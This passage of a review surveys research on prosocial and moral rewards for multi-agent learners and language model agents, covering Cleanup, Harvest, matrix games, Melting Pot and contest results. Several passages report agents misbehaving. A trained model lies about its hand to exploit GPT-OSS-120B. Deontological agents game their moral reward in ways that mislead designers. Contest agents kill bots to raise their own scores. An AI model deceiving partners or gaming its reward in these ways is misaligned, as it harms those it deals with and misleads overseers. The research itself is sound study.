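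Mohamed and colleagues brought the two parts together in October 2026 and called the result *self-referenced social preferences*. Each agent i learns a model fᵢ that predicts its own reward from what it observed, what it did and what it observed next. It then applies this model to another agent j:

r̂ᵢⱼ = fᵢ(oⱼ, aⱼ, oⱼ′)

Here oⱼ and oⱼ′ are j's observations before and after its action aⱼ. The estimate r̂ᵢⱼ is the reward that i would have received in j's place. If j walks onto an apple, for example, r̂ᵢⱼ is the reward i would get for an apple. The estimates then replace the true rewards in a standard social term, such as inequity aversion.

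This removes the need to see others' rewards, but during training every agent still receives everything the others observe and do. Competing car manufacturers might be as reluctant to share that information as their objectives. After training, each agent acts only on its own observations.

Mohamed and colleagues also added a *look-ahead* to correct the misjudgement of cleaners described under "Inequity aversion". It adds to j's running total the future reward that agent i would expect in j's position. Another option is to leave an agent's reward unchanged and use the estimates when updating its policy. Training then reinforces an action more strongly if the others fared better than expected at the time.

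### Estimated and true rewards compared

The table compares agents that estimated others' rewards with agents that saw the true rewards, in Cleanup with five agents and Harvest with seven. The benevolent agents gain when the others' average outcome rises. The self-referenced benevolent agents use the estimates in the policy update, while the self-referenced inequity-averse agents use them in the reward, with the look-ahead. Mohamed and colleagues tuned each type on three random seeds and tested it on eight new ones.

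| Agents | Cleanup, group total | Cleanup, poorest agent | Harvest, group total | Harvest, poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 | 5.4 | 211 | 27.9 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 0.6 |
| Benevolent, self-referenced | 1,286 | 83.1 | 416 | 8.5 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 964 | 95.9 | −1,935 | −771 |
| Inequity-averse, self-referenced | 1,353 | 251.5 | 271 | 0.3 |

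In Cleanup, the self-referenced agents did roughly as well as those that saw true rewards, and they shared the apples more evenly. Each inequity-averse self-referenced agent took about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. Among benevolent agents with true rewards, the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning.

In this comparison only the self-referenced agents had the look-ahead, which roughly doubled their return in Cleanup with five agents, so the result does not show that estimated rewards work better than true ones. Without the look-ahead, the self-referenced agents would probably have earned less than the inequity-averse agents with true rewards. The result also depended on group size. With three agents, inequity aversion worked better with true rewards, 820 against 664. With seven, the self-referenced agents earned 1,069 even without the look-ahead, against 345 with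 true rewards. Mohamed and colleagues suspect that exact rewards make every gap between agents look sharper than it is, but they did not test this.

True rewards led to a larger total in Harvest, where the reward model was weakest. The model learned mostly about the fining beam's 50-point penalty and less about apples, which were worth one point. But a single agent took about 560 of the 657 points in the larger total.

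The third game, Escape Room, tests whether agents will volunteer. At least three of the five agents must pull a lever in the same step, losing one point each, to open a door that gives 10 points to everyone standing at it. The best possible total is 17. Selfish agents never learned to pull the lever, while the self-referenced inequity-averse agents reached 17, as did those with true rewards. But the same three agents pulled the lever every time. Mohamed and colleagues then had each agent keep a record of estimated returns over past episodes and give its own gains less weight if it had been ahead. Each of the five agents now got through the door in some episodes, but the total fell to about 13. The agents had no way to agree whose turn it was, so the number that pulled the lever was what independent choices would produce.

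### When the guess is wrong

An agent that estimates others' rewards from its own experience cannot recognize a reward it has never received. In Escape Room, benevolent agents with these estimates in their reward but no look-ahead earned nothing, because none had ever been through the door and their models assigned no value to another agent's escape. Agents that specialize in cleaning may also forget the reward for eating an apple, so Mohamed and colleagues kept retraining each model on a store of the agent's own past rewards.

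Restricting each agent's view to the 15-by-15 window around itself caused a different failure. The self-referenced inequity-averse agents now earned nothing in Cleanup, even though the reward estimates still had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the true rewards. The failure came from the look-ahead, because agents misjudged the prospects of others whose windows showed unfamiliar parts of the map. They could therefore be wrong about how well off another agent was even when they correctly estimated what it had just received. Removing the look-ahead raised the return to 111, and adding it to agents with true rewards reduced theirs from 573 to zero. The benevolent agents, which used the estimates in the policy update, still earned about 1,280.

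The most basic risk is that other agents want different things. Mohamed and colleagues tested a mild case in which two of the five agents in Cleanup got two points per apple instead of one. A self-referenced agent valued every apple at its own rate and could not detect the difference. This did no visible harm, but the test was weak because agents that saw the true rewards did not adjust either, and in every group the two agents with doubled rewards got about twice the return of the others.

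The paper doesn't test agents that get rewards from different events, where the error could be much larger. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of a robot that gets a reward for plugging itself into a wall. If it judged a cat by its own standards, it would conclude that the cat would benefit from being plugged in too. Such a benevolent agent promotes what it would want in another's place, which is good for the other only to the extent that they want the same things. Bussmann and colleagues expect physical harm to generalize across many kinds of agent, but not tastes or task-specific rewards. They suggest letting others signal when something bad has happened to them, so that the agent can learn where its empathy fails. Mohamed and colleagues propose that an agent start from its own reward model and correct it by watching what others choose, which would require the kind of inference that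 Villin and Dimitrakakis studied.

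## Moral rewards in matrix games and language model agents

An agent that misjudges what others want can still follow a rule about how to treat them. To follow the rule "Do not defect against someone who has just cooperated", an agent only needs to remember the other player's last move. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, turned this rule and several other ideas from moral philosophy into intrinsic rewards. They tested the rewards in matrix games, in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect and a table gives their payoffs. Cooperation is one of the two available moves, so agents do not have to discover what it consists of, and the effect of each reward is easy to calculate. The same team later used the rewards in larger populations and to train a language model.

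### Three moral theories as rewards

Utilitarianism judges an act by the total welfare it produces, deontological ethics by whether it follows a norm, and virtue ethics by whether it expresses a trait such as fairness or kindness. With rᵢ for the agent's payoff in a round and rⱼ for its partner's, the intrinsic rewards are:

- *Utilitarian*: rᵢ + rⱼ
- *Deontological*: −ξ if the agent defects and its partner cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0
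- *Equality*: 1 − |rᵢ − rⱼ| / (rᵢ + rⱼ)
- *Kindness*: ξ if the agent cooperates, otherwise 0
- *Mixed*: w times the equality reward, plus 1 − w if the agent cooperates

Tennant and colleagues set ξ to 5 and w to 0.5. The moral agents learned from the intrinsic reward alone, so their own payoff affected their learning only where the formula includes it. The table applies the rewards to the paper's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, which gives a lone cooperator 1 point and two defectors 2 points each.

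| Agent's move, partner's move | Payoffs | Utilitarian | Deontological | Equality | Kindness | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Cooperate, defect | 1, 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.7 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4, 1 | 5 | −5 or 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Defect, defect | 2, 2 | 4 | −5 or 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The utilitarian agent gains a point by cooperating, whatever its partner does. It therefore prefers being exploited, which gives the two players a combined payoff of 5, to mutual defection, which gives them 4. The equality agent is rewarded for matching its partner's move, and mutual defection earns it as much as mutual cooperation. Like inequity aversion, its reward depends on the gap between the payoffs, but it ignores the size of the payoffs themselves.

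Only the utilitarian reward is altruistic in the motivational sense, because it always rises when the partner gains. The kindness and deontological rewards depend on what the agent does rather than on its partner's payoff. A kindness agent would keep cooperating even in a game where cooperation hurt both players.

### Moral agents in pairs

Tennant and colleagues paired every type of agent, including a selfish one, with every other type for 10,000 rounds and repeated each pairing 100 times. Each agent kept a small table of how valuable each move had been after each combination of previous moves.

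In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed agents always ended up cooperating with one another. They also cooperated with a selfish agent, which exploited them in every run. The mixed agent was no better protected than the kindness agent, because its reward is 0.7 for cooperating with a defector and only 0.5 for defecting against one. It would prefer to defect only if its equality weight were above 0.625.

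The exploitation of the deontological agent is more surprising, because its norm allows it to defect against a defector, but its reward gives it no reason to do so. All the values in its table start at 0, and the only nonzero reward is a penalty it can always avoid, so against a known defector both moves keep a value of 0. Its choice then depends on how the program breaks ties, so this result is weak evidence about whether agents that follow the norm are easy to exploit.

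The equality agent defended itself against the selfish agent by defecting, but two equality agents ended in mutual defection in half the runs, and the equality agent exploited the other moral agents in 15–20% of runs. As a result, the equality reward produced less equality than the other moral rewards did. Early in training, when the partner's moves are almost random, cooperating and defecting both give the equality agent an average reward of 0.7, so chance strongly influences which it learns first. With longer training, it slowly moved towards cooperation.

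The other two games were the Stag Hunt and a version of Chicken. The selfish agent cooperated more often in both, but it still exploited most moral partners in 56–57% of runs of Chicken and up to 43% of runs of the Stag Hunt. The Stag Hunt figure reflects poor learning, since defecting against a cooperator in that game earns 4 points, while cooperating earns 5.

### When agents choose their partners

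Agents in the fixed pairs could not leave a bad partner. In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) let agents choose their partners. In each of 30,000 episodes, all 16 agents saw everyone's last move, picked a partner and played one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The mixed populations of McKee and colleagues had differed only in how agents wanted reward divided. Here, the researchers combined the selfish agent and four moral types with four antisocial opposites:

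- an *anti-utilitarian* agent that tries to minimise the total payoff
- a *malicious* agent that gets a reward for defecting against cooperators
- an *inequality* agent that wants payoffs to differ
- an *aggressive* agent that gets a reward for every defection

Each of the nine populations had eight agents of one type and one of each other type.

Cooperation was highest, at about 70%, in groups with a utilitarian or kindness majority, and lowest in those with an anti-utilitarian majority. This is mostly explained by which agents were in each group. With a utilitarian majority, ten of the 16 agents had a utilitarian, kindness or deontological reward, and these types learned to cooperate almost always.

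A deontological majority also contained ten such agents, but cooperation was only about 60%. The deontological agents had learned to choose anti-utilitarian and aggressive partners, which defected against them every time. The deontological reward explains this choice. All agents made a random move in 5% of games, so even an agent that had learned the norm would occasionally defect. Each such defection against a partner that had just cooperated brought a penalty of 5, or an average of 0.125 per game. The agents avoided this penalty by choosing known defectors, against whom defecting was not penalized.

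Deontological agents received high intrinsic reward in this population but the lowest game payoffs of any type, and the partners that exploited them did especially well. A designer who monitored only the moral reward would have concluded that the deontological agents were succeeding.

The other unexpected effect was that the selfish agent cooperated nearly 40% of the time among equality agents. It mostly defected in almost every population, and even among utilitarians its cooperation fell to about 10%. Equality agents are not especially cooperative themselves, but they gain by matching their partner's move. If they expect a partner to repeat its last move, they will copy it, which would probably make cooperation more worthwhile for a selfish partner. The researchers did not test this explanation.

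Tennant and colleagues took partner choice from earlier work, in which it had led even purely selfish populations to cooperate. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) proves that two rules for choosing partners favour cooperation among agents that learn by directly adjusting the probabilities of their moves. The effect requires agents to differ in how often they cooperate, since otherwise their choice of partner makes no difference. The deontological agents show that rewards matter too, because partner choice can also benefit defectors if some agents prefer them as partners.

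### Moral rewards for a language model

Companies usually train language models on people's ratings of their answers, which leaves the values behind the ratings implicit. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) proposed training on an explicitly stated moral reward. They used Gemma2-2b-it, a very small open model with two billion parameters.

The prompt showed the payoffs as a table, stated both players' last moves and asked for the highest possible score. It called the moves "action1" and "action2" and did not mention the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that the model could not simply repeat what it had read about the game. The model played against either tit-for-tat, a fixed strategy that copies the other player's last move, or another learning copy of itself. Training with PPO lasted 1,000 episodes and updated a set of parameters about 5% the size of the model.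 Any answer other than the two permitted moves incurred a penalty of 6.

The researchers compared four rewards: the game payoff, the utilitarian reward, the deontological reward with ξ = 3, and the game payoff combined with the deontological penalty. In the game, a player who cooperates while the other defects gets 0 points, and two defectors get 1 each. Under the combined reward, defecting against a steady cooperator gives 4 − 3 = 1 point, while cooperating gives 3. If the partner has just defected, the penalty does not apply, and defecting gives one point more than cooperating. The combined reward therefore favours a strategy close to tit-for-tat.

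In training against tit-for-tat, the models learned what their rewards favoured:

- With the game payoff, the model learned to defect.
- With the utilitarian reward, it cooperated.
- With the deontological reward, it almost never defected against a cooperator, and it came to prefer cooperation in general.
- With the combined reward, it also spared cooperators but defected about half the time overall.

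The model trained on the selfish reward probably learned to defect because its training credited each move only with its immediate payoff. Over five rounds against a tit-for-tat player that starts by cooperating, constant defection earns 8 points and constant cooperation earns 15, so a model that took later rounds into account would have cooperated.

Tennant and colleagues tested whether a model could unlearn selfishness, in the sense of changing its priorities rather than losing the selfish strategy. They trained it on the game payoff for 500 episodes and then on a moral reward for another 500. Cooperation increased but did not reach the level of models trained on the moral reward throughout. In later tests, the retrained models played much like those models, though they fell somewhat further short of the moral standards.

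### How far the training carried over

Tennant and colleagues then tested the models in four other games, with the moves renamed "action3" and "action4". The deontological models almost never defected against a cooperator in any of them, but mostly defected against defectors. The same norm had produced unconditional cooperation in the small agents of 2023.

The utilitarian models cooperated in every game. In one game, two cooperators get 1 point each, two defectors get 4 each and players who choose differently get nothing. Against a partner that moves at random, always cooperating produces an average combined score of 1 point per round, while always defecting produces 4. The models had learned to cooperate, which maximised the combined score in the game they were trained on, rather than to choose whichever action maximised it in each game.

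Changes to the prompt raise doubts about whether the models had learned even that much. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the two original labels, the selfish model appeared highly moral and the moral models looked worse. Reversing the order of both the rows and the columns in the payoff table also made the selfish model look more cooperative than the moral ones. The models had apparently learned, in part, to choose a particular label or position. Success in the main tests on other games does not rule this out, because those tests kept the cooperative move first. The models' behaviour persisted under smaller changes, such as reversing only the rows or describing the payoffs in sentences.

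When prompts gave no payoffs, the models' choices were closer to random. One prompt offered a choice between cleaning the house with a flatmate and waiting for the flatmate to clean alone, which is much the same dilemma as Cleanup. The morally trained models leaned only slightly towards cooperating, and the selfish ones only slightly towards defecting. But prompts that mentioned a game, even if unrelated to the original one, produced choices resembling those from training. This could mean that the moral values had carried over to new situations, or that the models were picking the first label.

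### Self-interested training makes language models greedy

Training without a moral reward can remove a language model's existing cooperation. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained models from several families, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma, to maximise their own return against copies of themselves. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, all of them cooperated some of the time at first but drifted towards defection. The learning method took later rounds into account, so short-sighted training does not explain the drift.

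The researchers also designed Trust-and-Split, a conversational game in which two players divide coins worth 10 points each to one player and 1 point to the other. The players' private hands of rock, paper or scissors determine who values the coins more, so the players exchange messages before making their claims. They do best by telling the truth and letting the player who values the coins more take them all, since the roles even out over time. Self-interested models learned to report their hands honestly but still claim every coin.

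Piche and colleagues compared these models with others trained on the sum of both players' rewards, which is the utilitarian reward under another name. They also adapted a method called Advantage Alignment, which leaves the reward selfish but changes how the agent learns from it. An action's advantage, A, is how much better it turned out for an agent than expected. Ordinary training reinforces agent i's action at step t in proportion to Aᵢᵗ. Advantage Alignment uses

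Aᵢᵗ + βγ · Aⱼᵗ · Σₖ γᵗ⁻ᵏ Aᵢᵏ

where Aⱼᵗ is the partner's advantage, the sum covers agent i's earlier steps and β sets the strength of the added term. Suppose βγ is 1 and an action has an advantage of −0.3 for the agent and 0.5 for its partner. If the sum is 2, because the agent has been doing well, the total is 0.7 and training reinforces the generous action. If the sum is −2, the total is −1.3 and training discourages it. The agent learns to return good treatment and withhold it after bad treatment, somewhat like the Reciprocators described under "Social influence".

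These are the average points per round in Trust-and-Split:

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's points | Second agent's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | Self-interested | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed rewards | Summed rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed rewards | Self-interested | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Self-interested | 26.2 | 30.0 |
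| Advantage Alignment | Summed rewards | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Agents trained on summed rewards did best when paired with each other but were the easiest to exploit, as were agents with the utilitarian reward in the 2023 experiments. The exploiter gained less than one point compared with mutual cooperation, while its partner lost more than 32. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment earned less together but were harder to exploit, and they exploited unconditional cooperators to some extent. A new self-interested model learned to cooperate when the researchers trained it against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent.

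Training a new model against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to reason only briefly, had the opposite result. The new model learned to exploit the larger one, sometimes by falsely claiming to hold the winning hand. GPT-OSS-120B's cooperative habits from earlier training therefore did not protect it against a partner that had learned to abuse them.

Advantage Alignment is not yet dependable. Two of eight training runs ended in greedy behavior, and all three runs with a model from another family broke down under the same settings. The method also needs the partner's advantages during training, and it was tested with only two players.

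### What human text changes

Small agents in Cleanup struggle to discover how to cooperate, and human text makes this easier for language models. A language model can often work out what cooperation would look like before it gets any reward. In experiments by Piche and colleagues, some Qwen models briefly earned more than greedy play would bring before they became greedy. The incentive to free-ride remains, because training on a selfish reward still favours whatever increases the agent's own reward. A prosocial reward that works mainly by helping agents discover cooperation, as guilt may do in Cleanup, might therefore help a language model less than one that changes its incentives.

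Training on human text also makes it harder to tell what a reward has taught a language model. A small agent starts from random behaviour, so any consistent cooperation must have come from training, whereas language models already cooperate to varying degrees. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) reports that models with no training on the games cooperated less in a Prisoner's Dilemma than in a public goods game, and that moral framing also affected their choices. An experiment therefore needs to measure the model under the same conditions before training it with the reward. Tennant and colleagues could not do this properly because Gemma2-2b-it seldom gave a permitted answer before training, even when the prompt told it to follow a moral principle.

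The reward still affects what a language model learns about influencing others. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026), models played games such as Avalon, where some players have hidden roles. They became good at inferring those roles from discussion and learned to sway other players' votes when explicitly rewarded for it.

A moral reward in a simple game can change how a language model answers other moral questions. Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, trained larger models on the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoff plus a moral reward like that of Tennant and colleagues. On 200 yes-or-no questions about everyday morality and duties, a 27-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 78.0% to 66.5%. Training on the game payoff alone left it at 77.5%, so the moral reward appears to have caused the drop. A nine-billion-parameter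 model showed no such loss (81.0% before training, 83.0% after). In written scenarios that required a choice of action, the 27-billion-parameter model behaved about as ethically as before. It also resisted prompts urging bad behaviour much better than the untrained model did, though not completely.

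## Prosocially rewarded agents among unfamiliar partners

Rewording a prompt could change whether a language model cooperated. Changing an agent's partners also tests cooperation, but most of the experiments described so far did not do this. Researchers usually scored agents alongside others from the same training population, so a group that did well may have learned to cooperate in general or only with its own members. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a suite of games that distinguishes between the two. It found that agents rewarded for the whole group's success often did worse for themselves, though not for others, outside the group they had trained in.

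### How Melting Pot works

A population first trains in one game, by any method. The testers then freeze it and put some of its members among *bots*, background agents that it has never met. The map and rules stay the same. In some scenarios a few bots visit a majority of tested agents, and in others the tested agents are the visitors. Another test fills every place with copies of a single agent, to see what happens if everyone behaves as it does. The score is the average return of the tested agents, excluding the bots.

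Leibo and colleagues gave many of the bots special rewards to make them behave in particular ways. In Cleanup, for example, some bots nearly always clean, some never do, and some clean only while others are cleaning.

The 2021 version had 21 games and more than 80 scenarios. The researchers trained agents with three learning algorithms, first on each agent's own reward and then, in all but the purely competitive games, on the group's average reward, which is the simplest prosocial reward. They did not test inequity aversion, SVO or social influence, which might have performed differently. The table shows the returns per tested agent for V-MPO, the algorithm with the best average score.

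| Game | Company | Trained on own reward | Trained on group reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | training partners | 0.0 | 188.6 |
| Cleanup | three bots that never clean | 0.0 | 28.4 |
| Cleanup | one bot that cleans if another agent does | 65.8 | 250.5 |
| Cleanup | copies of one agent | 0.9 | 13.5 |
| Harvest, open map | training partners | 16.3 | 65.7 |
| Harvest, open map | two greedy bots | 16.2 | 24.5 |
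| Harvest, open map | six greedy bots | 15.9 | 13.4 |
| Harvest, open map | copies of one agent | 16.3 | 65.9 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | training partners | 7.3 | 18.6 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | two defecting bots | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | seven cooperating bots | 21.3 | 6.0 |
| Stag Hunt | training partners | 26.8 | 25.4 |
| Stag Hunt | seven bots that hunt hare | 20.8 | 3.7 |
| Metabolic Cycles | training partners | 185.6 | 73.7 |
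| Metabolic Cycles | one specialist bot | 122.7 | 41.4 |

Each figure rests on a single training run per game, so small differences mean little.

### Where the group reward helped

Prosocial rewards helped most clearly in Cleanup. Selfish agents never learned to clean with any of the three algorithms, but group-rewarded V-MPO agents did. They kept a large lead over the selfish agents when a bot would help, but three free riders cut their return by 85%.

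The free riders ate apples without cleaning, but they were probably not the only cause. The same seven agents had played every training episode together, so some could specialize in cleaning and others in eating. The tests draw agents at random and can draw the same agent more than once. If two of the seven did all the cleaning, four random draws would include neither of them about a quarter of the time. The test with copies supports this explanation, since seven copies of one agent earned only 13.5 each with no free rider present. The split into givers and takers that appeared under other prosocial rewards therefore also makes a group vulnerable to changes in its membership.

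Restraint in Harvest needs no division of labour, and there the copies did as well as the original group. With two greedy bots among the 16 players, the group-rewarded agents still earned more than the selfish ones, but with six they earned less, because the bots ate what the agents spared. The selfish agents earned about 16 whoever they played with, since they stripped the orchard themselves and left nothing for exploiters to take.

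On a map with walled rooms, selfish V-MPO agents earned 99.4 with their training partners, while group-rewarded agents earned 26.1. A single agent can guard the entrance to a room, and once it has the apples to itself, it gains by letting them regrow. An agent rewarded equally for everyone's apples has less reason to keep others out.

### Exploited, idle or unwilling to exploit

The group-rewarded agents were behind in every Stag Hunt scenario with bots, whichever algorithm trained them, and were ahead in only one of six in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Low scores like these can have different causes.

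Some prosocially rewarded agents did badly because their partners exploited them, as the six greedy bots did in Harvest. Others had hardly learned to do anything. In Metabolic Cycles, players must carry molecules around to keep two chains of reactions running. With the algorithm OPRE, selfish agents earned 237.9 with their training partners, while group-rewarded agents earned only 5.1 with theirs. Unfamiliar partners therefore did not cause the low score, which Leibo and colleagues attribute to the lazy-agent problem.

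Agents can also score badly because they decline to exploit others. When a lone visitor meets seven bots that cooperate unconditionally in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the test's designers regard defection as the right choice. A visitor that cooperates scores lower, although the bots are better off. Leibo and colleagues also measured the bots' returns in scenarios where the tested agents were not the majority. On average, the bots earned more alongside group-rewarded agents, except in the chemistry and cooking games, where those agents had not learned the task.

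But refusing to exploit does not explain the whole gap. The visitor earned 6.0 among cooperators but 18.6 among its training partners, who also cooperated. One possible reason is that it learned to leave many of the meetings to others, since a group-rewarded agent gains as much when two others meet and cooperate as when it takes part itself. The researchers did not investigate this.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes the following year's version, which has over 50 games and 250 scenarios. Group-rewarded agents again did worse than selfish ones overall but better in Cleanup and open Harvest. Contrary to the earlier results, they were also the best in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. The games, scenarios and details of the algorithms had changed, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

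The published charts can also mislead, because they rescale the scores in each scenario so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. In the 2021 test of Cleanup with free riders, the best return, 28.4, appears as a perfect score. In a coin-collecting game from version 2.0, none of the trained agents had learned to cooperate, and they all looked good only because random play scored so poorly.

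### Why a prosocial reward does not produce a discerning policy

A reward function assigns a value to every outcome, but training changes a policy only in the situations the agent encounters. When everyone in a group learns from the group's reward, defectors become rare during training, so the agents get little practice at recognizing and responding to them. Leibo and colleagues attribute the poor test scores in the Stag Hunt to this lack of practice. Group-rewarded OPRE agents earned 41.6 with their training partners but 2.4 among hare hunters, barely more than random play.

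The reward itself can also cause the problem, and comparing the two games helps distinguish these causes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that values both payoffs equally prefers to cooperate even with a defector, so defectors can exploit it however extensive or varied its training is.

In the Stag Hunt, by contrast, even a perfectly prosocial agent should stop hunting when its partner forages. With Peysakhovich and Lerer's payoffs, the pair gets a total of −1 if one hunts while the other forages, and 2 if both forage. If the agent keeps hunting, its policy is at fault rather than its reward.

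A designer may need to change the reward, the training partners or both. Guilty agents are exploitable because their reward includes no penalty when others are ahead of them. Training in a population with mixed SVO angles addresses the problem of training partners by making them more varied, although the selfish newcomer in Madhushani and colleagues' experiment learned to reciprocate cooperation only where that was in its own interest.

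### What the contest rewarded

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a public contest held in 2023. Twenty-three teams reached the final, which used 51 hidden scenarios in four games, including Cleanup and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Eight teams beat the best published baseline.

The winning entry did not learn. Its designers wrote a separate set of rules for each game, which the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes. In Cleanup, the agents first lined up along a wall. At step 35, the two nearest the water became cleaners and the others went to eat. In a game about claiming territory, each agent began with a fixed sequence of turns and shots. The agents treated any neighbour that did not do the same as a bot and attacked it when they could reach it.

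These agents could tell friends from strangers, which the group-rewarded agents could not, but they used this to favour their own side. Trivedi and colleagues found that high-scoring teams often left the bots with low returns, and that this was worst among hand-written entries. In one recording, two agents from the same team killed the only bot, then shared its territory. The organisers had defined cooperative intelligence as reaching one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, but their ranking counted only the tested agents' returns. They concluded that a future contest should use several measures of welfare.

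In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the contest results by labelling each scenario with the social abilities it required and estimating how much of each ability an entry had. The top entries were more likely to score well in scenarios that required no prosocial ability, and some lower-ranked entries were better at cooperating. The contest is therefore poor evidence about which training methods produce agents that cooperate with strangers.

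Results from two teams offer a little evidence on training partners. One team trained its agents on summed rewards and found that they improved when it added selfish bots to Cleanup. A second team added bots from the practice scenarios and saw no significant gain, though technical problems had slowed its training. The second team thought the ideal agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate with its own group and defect against everyone else. Its agents could not tell from the images they saw which players were in their group, so the team trained them simply to cooperate.

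*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a successor contest for language model agents, which still showed significant gaps in cooperation with new partners despite their better command of language.

### Cooperation from varied partners alone

In February 2026, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google kept the rewards selfish and varied the partners instead, in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. They used a Prisoner's Dilemma of 100 rounds. In each round, two cooperators get 1 point each, two defectors get nothing, and a lone defector gets 2 while its partner loses 1.

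Each learning agent played half its games against another learner and half against simple fixed players. Each fixed player had five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent was not told which kind of partner it had, so it had to work this out from the moves. Its network could remember the whole game, so it could adapt to a partner during the game without further training.

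The learners learned to cooperate with one another under two different algorithms. They ended up defecting against one another when the researchers removed the fixed players or told each agent whom it was facing. The learners therefore cooperated only when they had to work out their partner's strategy.

Weis and colleagues studied the process in stages. They first trained an agent only against fixed players, and it learned to find the best reply to each of them during the game. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned *extortion*, which means making cooperation the partner's best option while keeping the larger share.

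For example, suppose an extortioner always answers defection with defection, but answers cooperation with cooperation only 80% of the time. A partner that always cooperates averages 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 points per round, and one that always defects earns 0. An adaptive partner will therefore learn to cooperate, even though the extortioner earns 1.2. When the researchers paired two extortioners, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and further training strengthened the effect.

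The experiment shows that two players who meet repeatedly can cooperate without a prosocial reward. Advantage Alignment, described under "Moral rewards in matrix games and language model agents", also kept the reward selfish, but it needed a special learning rule and access to the partner's advantages. One of the two algorithms in this experiment, A2C, is standard. It was less stable than the other, though, and some pairs of A2C extortioners that had begun to cooperate later went back to defecting.

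It is much less clear that the method would work in Cleanup. Five random numbers are enough to produce a useful variety of partners in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperating is one of two moves. Random behaviour in Cleanup rarely includes sustained cleaning, so someone would have to build the varied partners first, as Melting Pot did with special rewards. Extortion also depends on responding to one particular partner, but in Cleanup an agent that stops cleaning in response to a free rider harms all the other players too. A prosocial reward may still help agents discover cooperation in such games, although it is not strictly required there either, since selfish PPO agents gathered hundreds of apples in some versions of Cleanup.

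The two approaches also produce different agents. Weis and colleagues' agents cooperate with partners whose behaviour depends on their own, but their training favours exploiting a partner that always cooperates, because defecting against it earns 2 points per round and cooperating earns only 1. Of the two methods, only the prosocial reward gives an agent a reason to cooperate with a partner that cannot or will not retaliate.

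## Reward networks evolved by group return

Designers chose the formulas for the prosocial rewards described so far, and usually tuned the weights until groups earned a high return. Wang and colleagues used simulated evolution for most of this work. A small neural network computed each agent's intrinsic reward from what all the agents were earning, and evolution shaped the network by selecting on apples and fines. Groups learned to cooperate in both Cleanup and Harvest, but only when the setup brought agents with prosocial rewards together.

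### Earlier searches for rewards

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, distinguished an agent's reward, which guides its learning, from its fitness, which rates its whole lifetime afterwards. Suppose an agent that learns from reward function r in environment e produces the history h(r, e), and F is the fitness function. The best reward function is then

r* = argmaxᵣ Eₑ[F(h(r, e))]

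This is the one with the highest average fitness across environments, and it need not resemble the fitness function at all.

In one experiment, a simulated animal lived for 75,000 steps on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Each step without hunger added a point of fitness. Drinking added no fitness, but the animal could not eat while it was thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions. The best one gave −0.05 when the animal was both hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry, and this small difference was enough to make it learn to drink. Some others made relief from thirst so attractive that the animal neglected food.

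In a second experiment, food appeared in boxes, but only in the second half of the animal's life. The best reward function made opening boxes rewarding from the start, so the animal already had the skill when it became useful. A search can favour a reward with no direct link to fitness because the reward makes up for something the agent finds hard to learn. A reward for other agents' apples might spread for the same reason.

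In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) evolved rewards for agents that played Capture the Flag in teams of two. Agents rewarded only for winning learned nothing, because one result after five minutes of play gave them little information about which actions mattered. The researchers therefore gave each of 30 agents its own internal rewards for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. A losing agent copied the policy and rewards of a better one, and the program then occasionally raised or lowered an inherited value by 20%.

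The reward for picking up the opponents' flag started high and fell during training, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opposing capture doubled. The trained agents beat strong human players. But teammates in this game win or lose together, so selection on winning did not have to overcome any conflict of interest within the team. Wang and colleagues used much the same training system for games in which group members do have such a conflict.

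### A network with two hidden units

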